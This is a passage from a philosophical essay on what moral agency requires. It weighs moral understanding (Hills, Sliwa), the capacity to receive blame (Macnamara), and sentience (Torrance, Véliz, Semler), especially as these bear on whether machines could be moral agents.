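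Himma can distinguish the knave from the planner if the deliberation in condition 3 is about what one *morally* ought to do. A moral agent would then have to be able to treat moral rules as reasons when deciding what to do, as well as answer questions about them. The knave would qualify and the planner would not, even after her course. This seems the better reading, because otherwise anyone who could plan would become a moral agent by passing an exam on moral rules.

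A computer program can fail in another way. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 48 machines with some ethical theory built in, and chose not to call them moral agents because that term is too contested. Some use moral rules to decide what to do, which the planner cannot do. The philosopher James Moor calls these explicit ethical agents. But clear cases are the ones a programmer can list in advance, so a program could get all of them right by looking them up.

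## Moral understanding and moral competence

Moral understanding means grasping *why* an act is right or wrong, well enough to apply the explanation to new cases. A program that looks up moral verdicts in a list knows, at most, *that* certain acts are wrong, and a four-year-old may know little more than that about hitting. Adding moral understanding to Himma's conditions for moral agency would exclude the program, because it cannot judge cases missing from its list. Whether it would also exclude the child, or many adults, depends on how much understanding a moral agent needs and whether that includes being able to explain one's moral judgments.

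### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills gives an unusually exact account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She holds that it takes six abilities. Suppose Ben promised to drive his friend Rosa to a hospital appointment, then cancelled that morning because he wanted to stay in bed. This was wrong because Rosa was counting on him and by then had no other way to get there. If Ben understands why it was wrong, he can do six things:

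1. Follow someone else's explanation. Rosa tells him that she turned down a lift from her sister because he had offered, and he sees why that matters.
2. Explain it in his own words. He tells his brother, "I left her stuck."
3. Get from the reason to the verdict. From the facts about Rosa's morning alone, he can work out that cancelling was wrong.
4. Get from the reason to the verdict in a similar case. He hears that a babysitter cancelled an hour before a nurse's night shift, too late for the nurse to find anyone else, and concludes that this was wrong too.
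5. Get from the verdict to the reason. Someone tells him only that he shouldn't have cancelled, and he realizes that the trouble was leaving Rosa without a lift, and not that he texted instead of phoning.
6. Get from the verdict to the reason in a similar case. When he hears that the babysitter acted wrongly, he can say that it was because the nurse was relying on her.

Hills thinks each ability is necessary and suspects that the six together are enough, provided the act is wrong and the reason is the right one. Semler points out that none of them requires consciousness, since they are abilities to reason and apply concepts in new situations. Whether there is a further kind of understanding that requires feeling is a separate dispute.

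The abilities that involve similar cases best distinguish understanding from a good memory. Ben might have memorised the rule "never break a promise", which gives the right answer about both Rosa and the babysitter. But the rule also implies that it would have been wrong to cancel three weeks ahead, when Rosa could easily have asked her sister. Someone who grasps the reason can see that cancelling then would have been much less serious, and perhaps not wrong at all.

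### Relying on an adviser

In Hills's example, Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. Hills says that if Mary is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But if someone asks Eleanor about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she has no idea what to say.

Paulina Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, discusses a more extreme case. Sara can hardly ever reach a true moral judgment on her own, but she has reliable advisers, willingly defers to them and generally acts rightly. Suppose she phones one of them about every moral decision. She then acts well and has many true beliefs about which acts are wrong, and if her advisers give reasons, she can repeat them. But she lacks a way of getting from the facts to a verdict, so she cannot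 decide when no adviser is available. She may also have trouble knowing when to call. If she calls only when a decision seems to raise a moral question, she is already relying on her own ability to recognise such questions. Without that ability, she would have to ask about every decision, however trivial.

Sliwa doubts that someone with so little moral ability could get even moral knowledge from advisers. Unlike doctors and lawyers, moral advisers are not licensed, so Sara has to identify a good one herself by recognizing qualities such as kindness, sincerity and good sense. If she can't recognize them, her adviser is reliable only by luck, and beliefs that are true by luck are not knowledge.

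One might object that small children learn right from wrong from parents they never chose or vetted. Sliwa answers in a note that even philosophers who think we may trust others by default expect us to be sensitive to signs that a speaker is unreliable. A six-year-old can do this to some extent, for instance by realizing that an uncle is joking when he says it is fine to kick the dog. If Sara would believe the uncle, it is hard to say she knows what is wrong, however good her usual advisers are.

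This doesn't mean there is anything wrong with taking moral advice. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations of why trusting others on moral matters can seem odd, including that we ought to gain and use moral understanding ourselves and that deferring may damage our character. Sreenivasen (2023) thinks there is no good objection to taking moral advice in the basic case, where someone else knows what you should do and you don't, and that you should often accept it. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, but sees no reason to think we would understand more by ignoring it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can also give us understanding if it is cooperative and not merely deferential.

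Most of this debate concerns people who can make moral judgments themselves but sometimes defer to others. A surgeon who takes a hard case to an ethics committee is plainly a moral agent. Sara's moral agency is in doubt because she may have no moral judgment of her own. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asks whether people who trust moral advice can pass the blame for what they do to the adviser, and she ends with an account of shared agency. But only agents can share agency, and if Sara would do anything her adviser called right, she would be more like the adviser's instrument than a partner.

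### Sliwa's alternative

Sliwa distinguishes the capacity for moral understanding from particular instances of it, as we distinguish colour vision from seeing that an apple is red. Suppose the death penalty is wrong. Someone who has been misled about how courts apply it may not understand why it is wrong, but she has the capacity if accurate information would lead her to understand why.

Moral agency depends on the capacity for moral understanding, so the distinction helps with JoJo, the dictator's son, who might be able to learn that torture is wrong. Sliwa would not count every ability to learn as this capacity. A newborn can learn English but does not yet have the capacity to speak it. Similarly, a person has the capacity for moral understanding only if some working part of her mind would already produce moral knowledge when given the evidence. JoJo has it now if he would see what is wrong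 with torture once he got to know one of his victims, but not if he would first need years of training before a victim's pain seemed to count against anything.

On Sliwa's account, the capacity for moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, by reasoning or in other ways. To understand why an act is wrong is to know enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. Similarly, we call a drawer empty when there is no junk in it, though it would not count as empty by the standards of a vacuum chamber, because it is full of air. Eleanor and Mary therefore differ in how much they know. Mary knows about the crowded stalls, the unsuitable food and the young taken from their mothers, while Eleanor knows only that farming is somehow cruel. This is why Mary can say what would change if the animals had better conditions.

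Stephen Grimm objects that more knowledge does not always produce understanding. A student might accept every step of a proof on her teacher's word and still not see why the theorem is true. Sliwa replies that accepting a sentence is different from knowing what it says. If a doctor tells two people that their friend died of small cell carcinoma, the one with medical training learns more. Part of the student's problem may be that she doesn't know what the steps mean, but she could know that and still miss how they fit together. Sliwa would presumably say that this too is something the student doesn't know. The two sides would then agree about what the student can't do and disagree mainly about what to call it. Hills and Sliwa disagree about a question that matters more for moral agency, which is whether a person who understands must also be good at reasoning and explaining.

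Sliwa's view also explains the term "moral competence", which Behdadi and Munthe list among the requirements that go beyond practical rationality and credit to her earlier article *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2015). In the 2017 article, she describes an extremely morally competent person as someone who, in any situation she finds herself in, does the right thing because it strikes her as right. It must also strike her as right because she is responding to what matters morally in the situation. A man who returns a lost wallet only because the neighbours are watching isn't acting on a sense that it is right. If he returns it because his horoscope has convinced him that he should be honest that day, he does think it is right, but not because he is responding to what matters morally. Moral competence in Sliwa's sense therefore includes acting well, which none of Hills's six abilities does.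 Whether such acts also deserve moral credit depends on their moral worth.

### Decent but inarticulate, fluent but wrong

Sliwa gives the example of Julie, who is honest, caring and kind, and reliably does the right thing for the right reasons. If someone asks why she helped, she shrugs and says that it would have been unkind not to. She may also be poor at drawing conclusions about abstract cases. On Hills's account, Julie seems to lack the second ability and possibly several of the others, so she does not understand why the right thing is right. Sliwa thinks that Julie understands this deeply and that her friends would be wise to go to her for help. When a friend is dreading a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, Julie asks how the arguments usually go and who else will be there. The friend realizes that there is a way to calm things down without upsetting everyone else.

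It's hard to deny that Julie understands something. But she is less inarticulate than Sliwa suggests. Her questions pick out the facts that matter, which is much of what Hills's fifth ability involves, and "it would be unkind" is already a short explanation. Hills could accept that Julie understands by taking a broad view of what counts as explaining. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) discusses a version of the view that understanding is a grasp of why an act is wrong, in which people need not be able to put the reason into words. That seems right, as long as Julie can tell the reason apart from everything else in the situation. If she had no idea whether she was helping a man because he was hurt or because he was wearing a hat, her good record would be puzzling and we would hesitate to call it understanding.

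Sliwa also argues that we can come to understand something without reasoning our way to it. George Orwell described walking behind a condemned prisoner in Burma and watching him step aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell wrote that until then he had never realized what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Hills could reply that her account describes what people who understand can do, however they came to understand, and Orwell could certainly explain himself afterwards. But Sliwa adds that experience can improve people's understanding by helping them notice things. For instance, a woman who has worked in a hostile office may become quicker to spot harassment without getting any better at arguing about it.

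Julie's opposite argues very well but gets real cases wrong. Sliwa mentions philosophers who reason very well about fairness but fail to notice gender inequality around them. Such a philosopher might lecture on the fair division of labour and then ask the only woman in his department to take the minutes for the tenth meeting in a row. He may well have all six of Hills's abilities. If someone described the pattern to him, he would immediately say that it was unfair and explain why. But he has never noticed it, and Hills's list does not include noticing, because her third and fourth abilities start from information the person already has.

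A colleague of his might know about all ten meetings and still insist that they are fair because everyone gets the same salary. However fluent he is, he lacks the third ability in this case. On Hills's account, therefore, only the colleague falls short. On Sliwa's, both men do, since neither gets moral knowledge from the evidence in front of him. Sliwa's account is better here, and it agrees with Himma, who included spotting the relevant facts in moral knowledge.

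Still, Julie and both philosophers are moral agents. The woman with the minutes could fairly blame the lecturer for not noticing, because he is capable of it.

### Moral agents don't have to be wise

Hills connects moral understanding with virtue. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* explains that, in her view, a virtuous person is an authority on what is right and is "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on advice only has access to one. This is a reasonable ideal of character but a poor test of moral agency, because people who fall short of virtue can still do wrong and deserve blame for it.

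Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor set a very high standard for moral agency itself. In their 2020 definition, which Semler quotes, moral agents understand "in a holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense, the fabric of moral life". Semler doubts that most humans have this understanding. People often follow their intuitions and find that their moral judgments conflict, and even philosophers struggle to form fully coherent views.

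Such a demanding requirement would also excuse people who deserve blame. Suppose a man drives home after five pints. He knows that drunk drivers kill people, but he has never thought about it further. His understanding is shallow, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. If it were one, people could avoid blame by taking care never to think about what they were doing.

A more reasonable requirement is only that a moral agent have some ability to see what counts against an act and to recognize it in cases that nobody has explained. The drunk driver has this ability. Sara has some of it if she can tell a decent adviser from a bad one. A four-year-old also has some if she says that hitting is wrong because it hurts and works out for herself that pinching must be wrong too. Requiring moral understanding therefore doesn't clearly separate the child from an adult. If we hold her less accountable,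 that may be because she understands so few things this way or has so little control over her temper.

Even a good grasp of why acts are wrong may not be enough for moral agency. Dishaw distinguishes understanding why an act is wrong from understanding how its wrongness bears on what one should do. A person shows the second kind of understanding when she realizes that an act would be wrong and treats this as a decisive reason not to do it. The efficient planner might gain all six of Hills's abilities from her course on morality and still lack this second kind of understanding.

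## Moral sensibilities: being able to receive blame and feel guilt

Suppose the man with the broken leg shouts at the planner that she had no right to do that to him. Even after her course on morality, she would treat his anger as one more thing that might delay her. She wouldn't feel guilty or think of making it up to him. Some philosophers would say that she is not a moral agent for this reason. They start from what we do when we blame someone and infer what capacities the person blamed must have.

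The "moral sensibilities" requirement that Behdadi and Munthe list comes from Coleen Macnamara's version of this argument. Her own term is "moral competence", and she uses "moral sensibilities" only when quoting the philosopher Gary Watson.

### Resentment as moral address

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson turned the debate about responsibility away from determinism and toward the ways people respond to each other. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they slipped or did it out of contempt, but you will resent it far more if they meant it. Strawson calls such responses reactive attitudes. They include resentment and gratitude for how others treat us, indignation on other people's behalf, and guilt about what we have done.

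If the man slipped, he has an excuse, but you could still resent him on another occasion. If the person is a small child or severely deluded, you may stop thinking of them as someone to resent at all. Strawson says we then take the objective attitude and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train.

Watson asked why being a child exempts someone from blame. In a passage quoted in Wang's *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge* (2021), Watson answers that with children the reactive attitudes "lose their point as forms of moral address". To resent someone is to direct a complaint and a demand at him, which makes little sense if he cannot understand the demand. The exemption can't be due to resentment having no effect on children, since a scolded four-year-old may well stop biting.

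Later philosophers disagree about how much a person must be able to do to receive blame. Suppose Owen borrows his friend Tess's car, dents the door and returns it without a word. Watson thinks Owen must be able to understand that he owed Tess more consideration. Stephen Darwall adds that he must be able to recognize her authority to demand it. David Shoemaker, who co-wrote the study of JoJo, thinks Owen must also be able to feel something of what Tess feels, because her anger is partly an attempt to get him to feel it.

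### Macnamara's argument

Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* (2015), looks for an argument that all of these philosophers could accept. Applied to Owen, it goes like this:

1. A morally responsible agent is a candidate for blame. Owen is one, whether or not he deserves blame for the door.
2. Blame is resentment or indignation, and it has an addressee, the wrongdoer. Macnamara compares it to telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms instead, the demand has not had the response it called for.
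3. So a candidate for blame must be a suitable addressee. In general, a candidate for a role must be able to do what the role consists in. A groom, for example, must be able to make a promise. An addressee must be able to take up what someone addresses to him.
4. Taking up blame means sincerely acknowledging one's fault, typically by feeling guilty and then apologizing and making amends. Owen feels bad, admits what he did and pays for the door.
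5. Guilt is a way of appreciating, emotionally, the significance of having done wrong. Being able to feel it therefore takes moral competence, and not just competence with reasons in general.
6. So a morally responsible agent must have moral competence.

Macnamara leaves open which other capacities a person needs to take up blame. She also assumes, without defending it here, that blame is fundamentally an emotion, which T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith deny.

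Scanlon raises another problem for step 2. Tess may never tell Owen that she resents him, and it is odd to call a feeling she keeps to herself a form of communication. Macnamara replies that a message can exist before anyone sends it. A "No Trespassing" sign still in the garage is a message because it has content and its function is to get people to act on that content. Tess's resentment also has content, that Owen did wrong, and Macnamara argues that its function is to get him to accept this by feeling guilty.

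She uses "function" roughly as biologists do when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts exist now partly because hearts pumped blood in the past. So she needs to show that resentment has often produced guilt, and that this helps explain why people still feel resentment.

For the first claim, she cites evidence that emotions in one person's face produce emotions in others, as when fearful faces make other people afraid. She admits that nobody has shown that resentful faces produce guilt, and relies on the everyday observation that they often do when the resentment is fair and the other person isn't too defensive. For the second, she suggests that guilt leads people to repair their relationships, which holds communities together. Children who grow up in these communities learn to care about moral values, and so feel resentment when others violate them.

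This explanation is plausible, but it involves many causal steps and has little direct evidence. Resentment might also have lasted because angry people frighten others into behaving better.

### Wrongdoers who won't listen

Matthew Talbert objects that blame can be appropriate even when there is no hope that the blamed person will respond. Prisoners in Nazi concentration camps surely blamed the guards, and their condemnation was not pointless just because the guards were unmoved. Talbert finds it strange to suppose that this condemnation was appropriate only because a guard might conceivably have repented at the last minute.

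Macnamara borrows part of her reply from Watson, who distinguishes people who *won't* respond from people who *can't*. A guard who loves his children already has some moral concern that he could extend to his prisoners, but someone who has never had any has nothing to extend. Macnamara compares blaming such a person to promising a donkey a carrot, an example from J. L. Austin. The promise fails because a donkey isn't the kind of thing one can make a promise to, not because it would ignore the promise.

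This also helps with a problem Watson noticed in his own approach. If blame makes sense only when wrongdoers share enough of our moral outlook to understand it, extreme evil might excuse the people who have it. But a person can be able to understand a demand even while rejecting it completely.

Talbert could answer that the prisoners would have been right to blame even a guard who could not understand them. He thinks people sometimes protest simply to affirm that they matter, however the wrongdoer interprets it. Smith similarly holds that when we blame the slaveholders of the past, we want people alive today to keep acknowledging what the slaveholders did. Macnamara replies that people can use blame for purposes other than its function, just as someone can prop a door open with a stapler. She compares blame to an open letter, which has one addressee although anyone may read it.

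But blame may have several functions, not just several uses. Wang points out that blame also signals that the blamer is committed to a norm and is good at noticing when others break it. Erin's boss, Pam, keeps giving her unpaid extra work and sees nothing wrong with it because she is sure there is no such thing as too much work. Erin can't make Pam feel guilty by blaming her, but she can still show Pam that she takes the norm seriously. Wang thinks this may be enough to make the blame appropriate, just as a model at a fashion show can wear a ring as decoration even if it tells nobody whether she is married. So Macnamara needs to explain why the function of producing guilt, in particular, determines who is a candidate for blame. Wang thinks Macnamara's argument would be strongest if it allowed someone to be a responsible agent in some contexts but not in others.

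Part of an explanation may be that receiving a signal is too easy. A dog can learn that its owner is serious about keeping it off the sofa, but this doesn't make the dog a candidate for blame. Being able to accept that one has done wrong does seem special, though it is less clear that this has to involve guilt.

### Taking up blame without guilt

Macnamara acknowledges this gap in a note, where she says an opponent could claim that blame calls for some response that requires no moral competence. She calls the objection important but does not answer it, because nobody had yet published it.

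Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, describes a man who promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. The friend finds out and resents it, which stings, so the man keeps his promises in future. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the sting did not make it wrong. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly trains behaviour, and that an agent need only be sensitive to approval and disapproval to be shaped by it.

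The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes another possibility, a military robot with "machine guilt". When people blame the robot, it represents what it did as wrong, along with how serious the wrong was, and then revises how it evaluates similar acts. It does this without feeling anything unpleasant. The essay describes human guilt, too, as partly a mechanism for correcting errors.

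Unfair blame is a good test of these proposals. Suppose a commander angrily blames the robot for accepting the surrender of enemy soldiers. If blame alone is enough to change its values, the robot will learn to shoot people waving white flags. Similarly, if the man at the bar cares only about the sting of blame, he will learn to break his promises once his friends start laughing at people who keep them. Such a being is easy to train, but it can't tell deserved blame from undeserved blame, so it isn't taking up blame. The robot in the essay might do better, since its designers are supposed to make it sensitive to moral considerations as well as to criticism.

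Now suppose Owen can tell the difference. He agrees that he wronged Tess, pays for the door because he owes it to her, and tells her the truth from then on, but he feels no worse than if he had forgotten to buy milk. Tess may well want a friend who would feel bad about it. But it would be strange for her to conclude that she was wrong to blame him, since he understood her complaint and did what it called for.

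If this is right, step 4 of Macnamara's argument is too strong, but her conclusion may survive. To acknowledge his fault sincerely, Owen still has to see that what he did was wrong and treat this as a reason to put it right. That takes moral competence, even if not guilt. The planner would still fail. She could learn to say sorry whenever it shortened a delay, but her reason for apologizing could not be that she had wronged someone.

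### Does the word "wrong" depend on moral emotions?

Raffaele Rodogno would question whether an Owen who never felt guilt could see that he had done wrong. As a neo-sentimentalist, Rodogno thinks, roughly, that judging an act wrong involves judging that emotions such as guilt or resentment would be appropriate. Semler reports his view that we can use the concept of wrongness correctly only if we "master the normative attribution of certain emotions". Rodogno illustrates this with a blind person who can identify colours with a device but cannot grasp why some of them are calming.

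Semler's main reply is that this standard for having a concept is too high. She cites Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who knows everything physical about the world but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether the scientist learns something new when she first sees red, but they generally assume she already has the concept of red. Semler also thinks the blind person could grasp more about colours and moods than Rodogno allows. The blind person could learn that blue calms people and how this works in the brain, and might guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood.

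Semler adds that a philosophical zombie would use the word "wrong" exactly as we do. This point is less convincing, because Rodogno could say that the zombie uses the word without having the concept.

However, the blind person does depend on people who can see, because nobody could have told her that blue is calming if nobody had ever seen a colour. Similarly, perhaps there would be no concept of wrongness to learn if nobody had ever felt guilt or resentment, but it doesn't follow that everyone who learns the concept must have felt them. Even Rodogno's formula seems to require only knowing when an emotion is appropriate. Someone who has never grieved can know that grief is appropriate when a friend dies and not when an umbrella goes missing.

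### Responsibility and moral agency

Even if Macnamara's argument works, it may cover only one kind of responsibility. Shoemaker distinguishes three, which Gogoshin summarizes by the feature of the agent that each depends on:

- *Attributability* depends on character. Owen's silence about the dent may show that he is a coward.
- *Answerability* depends on the agent's judgments about what matters. Tess can ask Owen why he thought it was better to say nothing, and he can defend that judgment or give it up.
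- *Accountability* depends on regard for others. Tess can resent how little Owen considered her, provided he is capable of considering her.

Someone incapable of regard for others could still be a coward and could still explain his choices. Macnamara's argument is about resentment and indignation, so it shows at most what accountability requires.

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent has to be accountable. Himma and Darwall think so. For Darwall, having moral obligations just *is* being a candidate for blame. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on machine ethics, hold instead that a machine could do the right thing and justify it without being responsible for what it does. Behdadi and Munthe reply that this view has a drawback. We normally think that when a moral agent does something wrong, the wrong belongs to that agent, who may then deserve blame. If we drop accountability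 from moral agency, that link is no longer true by definition.

Moral agency can be linked to the ability to receive blame without being based on it, because blame comes after the act. Macnamara discusses a related problem about the dead. She says that blaming them misfires in one respect, since they cannot take up the blame, but can still be accurate about what they did when they were alive.

The same is true of some living people. Suppose that a week after denting the car, Owen has a brain injury that leaves him unable to feel guilt or understand an accusation. He was still a moral agent when he decided to say nothing, because he could see then that he owed Tess the truth, and he could have told her. Usually a person who can see this beforehand can also see afterwards that he has let someone down. A lasting inability to receive blame is therefore good evidence that someone is not a moral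 agent, but moral agency depends on whether the person could recognize the moral reason when he acted.

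## Empathic rationality and the need for feeling

When Owen decided to say nothing about the dented door, he could see that he owed Tess the truth. He also knew how it feels to be let down, because it had happened to him. In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008), the philosopher Steve Torrance considers the view that moral agency requires knowing from experience how such things feel. On this view, a being that had never felt anything could not be a moral agent, however well it reasoned.

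### Torrance's argument

The argument, as *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Tollon, 2019) explains, begins with an artificial agent imagined by Torrance. The agent can tell which beings have feelings, knows that they therefore have interests, and can predict how its actions would affect them, but it feels nothing itself. If it is looking after a toddler who reaches for a hot stove, it predicts that she will burn her hand and that this will hurt, so it moves her away.

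Torrance thinks that praising this agent, as some people would, reflects an anaemic idea of moral agency. When people decide what to do, they can identify emotionally with those their decision will affect, and he holds that a moral agent must be able to draw on this. He calls this kind of practical reasoning *empathic rationality* and contrasts it with purely cognitive or intellectual rationality, in which an agent works out what will happen to other people without identifying with them emotionally. He argues that an agent with only intellectual rationality would not truly understand what its actions do to others.

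The full argument has three links:

1. Moral agency requires empathic rationality.
2. Empathic rationality requires sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain.
3. Sentience probably requires a living body that organizes and maintains itself.

If all three are right, robots built with anything like present computer technology are unlikely to be moral agents in the full sense. Torrance calls this the organic view. He writes that it "may not be correct" but that people working on machine ethics need to take it seriously.

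Torrance's 2005 forerunner of the article, *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, even gives an example that counts against it. A ski resort lets a computer system decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. If the system opens a dangerous slope, we may hold it accountable in a way we would never hold a faulty cable car, although it has no more feelings or interests than the cable car. Torrance grants that there is a reasonable case for calling the system responsible in some sense, but this sense seems weak. The resort would repair or replace the system, and an injured skier would resent the managers who had relied on it.

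### Accepting only part of the argument

Sentience is not enough for empathic rationality. The efficient planner may know how a broken leg feels because she once broke her own, but this memory plays no part in her decision when she counts the man's injury as a 5-minute delay.

Whether moral agency requires sentience depends on what "empathic" means. If empathic rationality involves feeling by definition, then it requires sentience. But it is then much less obvious that moral agency requires empathic rationality, since this would exclude an agent that took other people's pain very seriously without feeling anything. If empathic rationality is only the ability to give weight to other people's experiences for their own sake, it is hard to deny that a moral agent needs it, but we need an argument that only sentient beings can have it.

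People can also accept that moral agents must be sentient without accepting that sentience requires a living body. For example, Himma thinks moral agency requires consciousness, but that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious. Conversely, someone might believe that only living things can feel and that moral agency doesn't require feeling.

The case for a living body relies on the idea of autopoiesis, or self-creation, from the philosophy of biology. A single cell, for example, exchanges material with its surroundings and maintains the boundary between itself and them. Torrance draws on philosophers who conclude that a living thing therefore has purposes of its own, whereas a dishwasher's purpose comes from the people who make and use it. Autopoiesis depends on how a thing is organized, not on whether it is natural, so an artificial organism could qualify, though Torrance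 says it would then no longer clearly be a machine.

Tollon objects that plants and single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, and it would be quite a stretch to say that they have experiences. This weakens the case for Torrance's claim but doesn't refute it, because he claims only that self-maintenance is necessary for sentience, not that it is sufficient. If a plant can maintain itself without feeling anything, feeling must depend on something else as well, and we need a reason to think that only living things could have it. Tollon asks why it couldn't arise from programming, and finds no answer in Torrance.

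### What if we can't tell who is sentient?

Tollon also objects that the organic view gives no clear criterion for sentience. He borrows an example from Daniel Dennett, in which surgeons are about to reattach a man's severed arm. The nerves in the arm may still react if someone pricks it, but the arm isn't suffering, because suffering requires a mind. So we need to know which things have the right sort of mind, and Tollon thinks we tend to judge this by how closely a creature resembles us. Most people accept that apes are sentient but have doubts about molluscs. He adds that we can't even be sure that other humans have the inner states the organic view requires.

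Tollon therefore prefers an account of moral agency based on how a being functions. He also rejects the assumption that every moral agent must be a moral patient. On his account, a machine could be morally responsible for what it did even if it could not appreciate being punished.

Torrance had already replied to similar doubts in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (2014), where he defends the realist position that there is a fact about whether a being is conscious, even if nobody can establish it. He imagines a robot gardener that shows every sign of distress when its owner mistreats it for not weeding well enough. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel hold that whether such a robot is conscious depends on the attitudes society comes to adopt. Torrance thinks society could get this wrong, either by protecting robots that feel nothing or by ignoring robots that suffer.

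To support this, Torrance imagines a conference of robots, centuries from now, debating whether humans are conscious. A human in the audience would surely think the question had a right answer, whatever the robots decided. He also compares the question to whether there is life in another solar system. Astronomers may disagree about what would count as good evidence of such life, but whether it exists doesn't depend on what they agree.

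This seems to be a good reply to Tollon's doubts about other minds. Courts often find it hard to establish whether someone intended to kill, but intention still matters to whether the killing was murder. Similarly, sentience could be necessary for moral agency even if we sometimes can't tell who has it.

However, Torrance's realism does little to show that sentience *is* necessary for moral agency. He connects consciousness with moral status mainly because conscious beings can be satisfied or suffer, so our actions can make their lives better or worse for them. This is a good reason to think that only sentient beings can be wronged, but it doesn't show that a being must be sentient to do wrong. He says that a conscious being has moral worth at least as a patient and only "maybe" as an agent. *Modelling consciousness-dependent expertise in machine medical moral agents* (Torrance and Chrisley,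 2015) suggests that consciousness plays a key role in moral expertise, but a being can be a moral agent without being an expert.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues more directly that moral agents must be able to feel. Her title refers to philosophical zombies, which act like people but have no experiences. She starts from a version in which the zombie is also physically identical to a person. Some philosophers argue that if such a being could exist, consciousness must be something beyond the physical body.

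A moral zombie would behave exactly as human moral agents do. It would give to charity, betray its friends and apologize to them afterwards, all without feeling kindness, malice or remorse. It could do a lot of good and harm, but that does not make it a moral agent, since a hurricane can too. Véliz argues that it could not be one because it is not sentient. She focuses on pleasure and pain instead of consciousness in general, so a being that could see colours and shapes but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would presumably not be a moral agent in her view either.

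Part of Véliz's argument is that, as Hume held, beliefs alone do not move us to act morally. A reason has to matter to us, and she thinks nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Such a being could have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. She concludes that it could not act for moral reasons. A robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping, for instance, is following an instruction. It has no desire to help her and isn't offering because her arms hurt.

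Véliz also thinks that people need to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. Suppose a woman asks a zombie that has never felt pain to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. She also describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab". When we think of doing something that might injure someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, which helps guide what we do.

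Some of her examples would work just as well if feeling had nothing to do with moral agency. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such an algorithm can't wonder whether it is wrong to prey on these people, and it can't resign, but this may be because it can't question its goals rather than because it can't feel. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI lacks genuine agency partly because it can't reflect critically on itself, though they don't rule out that future systems might be different. A moral zombie could resign from the college in apparent disgust, so it is a better test of whether feeling matters.

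Véliz considers the objection that behaving like a moral agent in every way is enough to be one. She replies that programmers have to rely on rough substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a program designed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. That may be a serious problem for real programs, but not for the zombie, which by definition behaves just as people do and so has its children vaccinated as they do.

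Her more important worry is that if we blame algorithms, the people who design and use them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but blaming one agent does not always excuse another. If hospital managers knowingly let a drunk surgeon operate, both they and the surgeon are to blame.

Véliz also argues that greater intelligence would not make a machine a moral agent. She cites Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might not care about anyone's welfare. But the thesis also seems to allow an unfeeling machine whose final goal is other people's welfare. To deny that such a machine is a moral agent, Véliz needs her claim that pursuing a goal without feeling anything is not really valuing it.

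### Semler's four capacities

Semler rejects that claim. She imagines a group of philosophers helping to build a robot that will be a moral agent. They can give it anything except consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that moral agency requires.

The robot could *act*, because acting requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which need not involve any particular feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport when she goes there, but there is nothing it is like to have this belief. Thea wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, and she can want it without feeling a craving. On a popular philosophical account, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs in the right way to produce action. Other accounts connect desire with pleasure, but Semler says that if getting what we want *causes* pleasure, the pleasure must be different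 from the desire.

It could also have *moral concepts*, because on Semler's view a being can know enough about pain without ever having felt it.

The robot could be *responsive to moral reasons*. This means noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and deciding differently when the reasons change. For instance, someone dividing money between two people might divide it differently after learning that one had stolen from the other. Semler thinks the robot could do all this. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason.

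Finally, the robot could have *moral understanding*, since Semler thinks none of Hills's six abilities requires feeling. It could also have cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and could use this when deciding how to treat them.

Véliz would say that the robot still can't feel the pull of a reason. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems quickly and do something about them. But people can act on reasons whose pull they don't feel, as when an exhausted father gets up for a crying baby though he feels only a wish to stay in bed. Feelings can also lead people astray. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they wouldn't feel fear or frustration.

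She adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only to make themselves feel better. If someone can help a friend for the friend's sake, a good feeling doesn't have to be the motive. An unfeeling agent might even have more desires about other people than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself.

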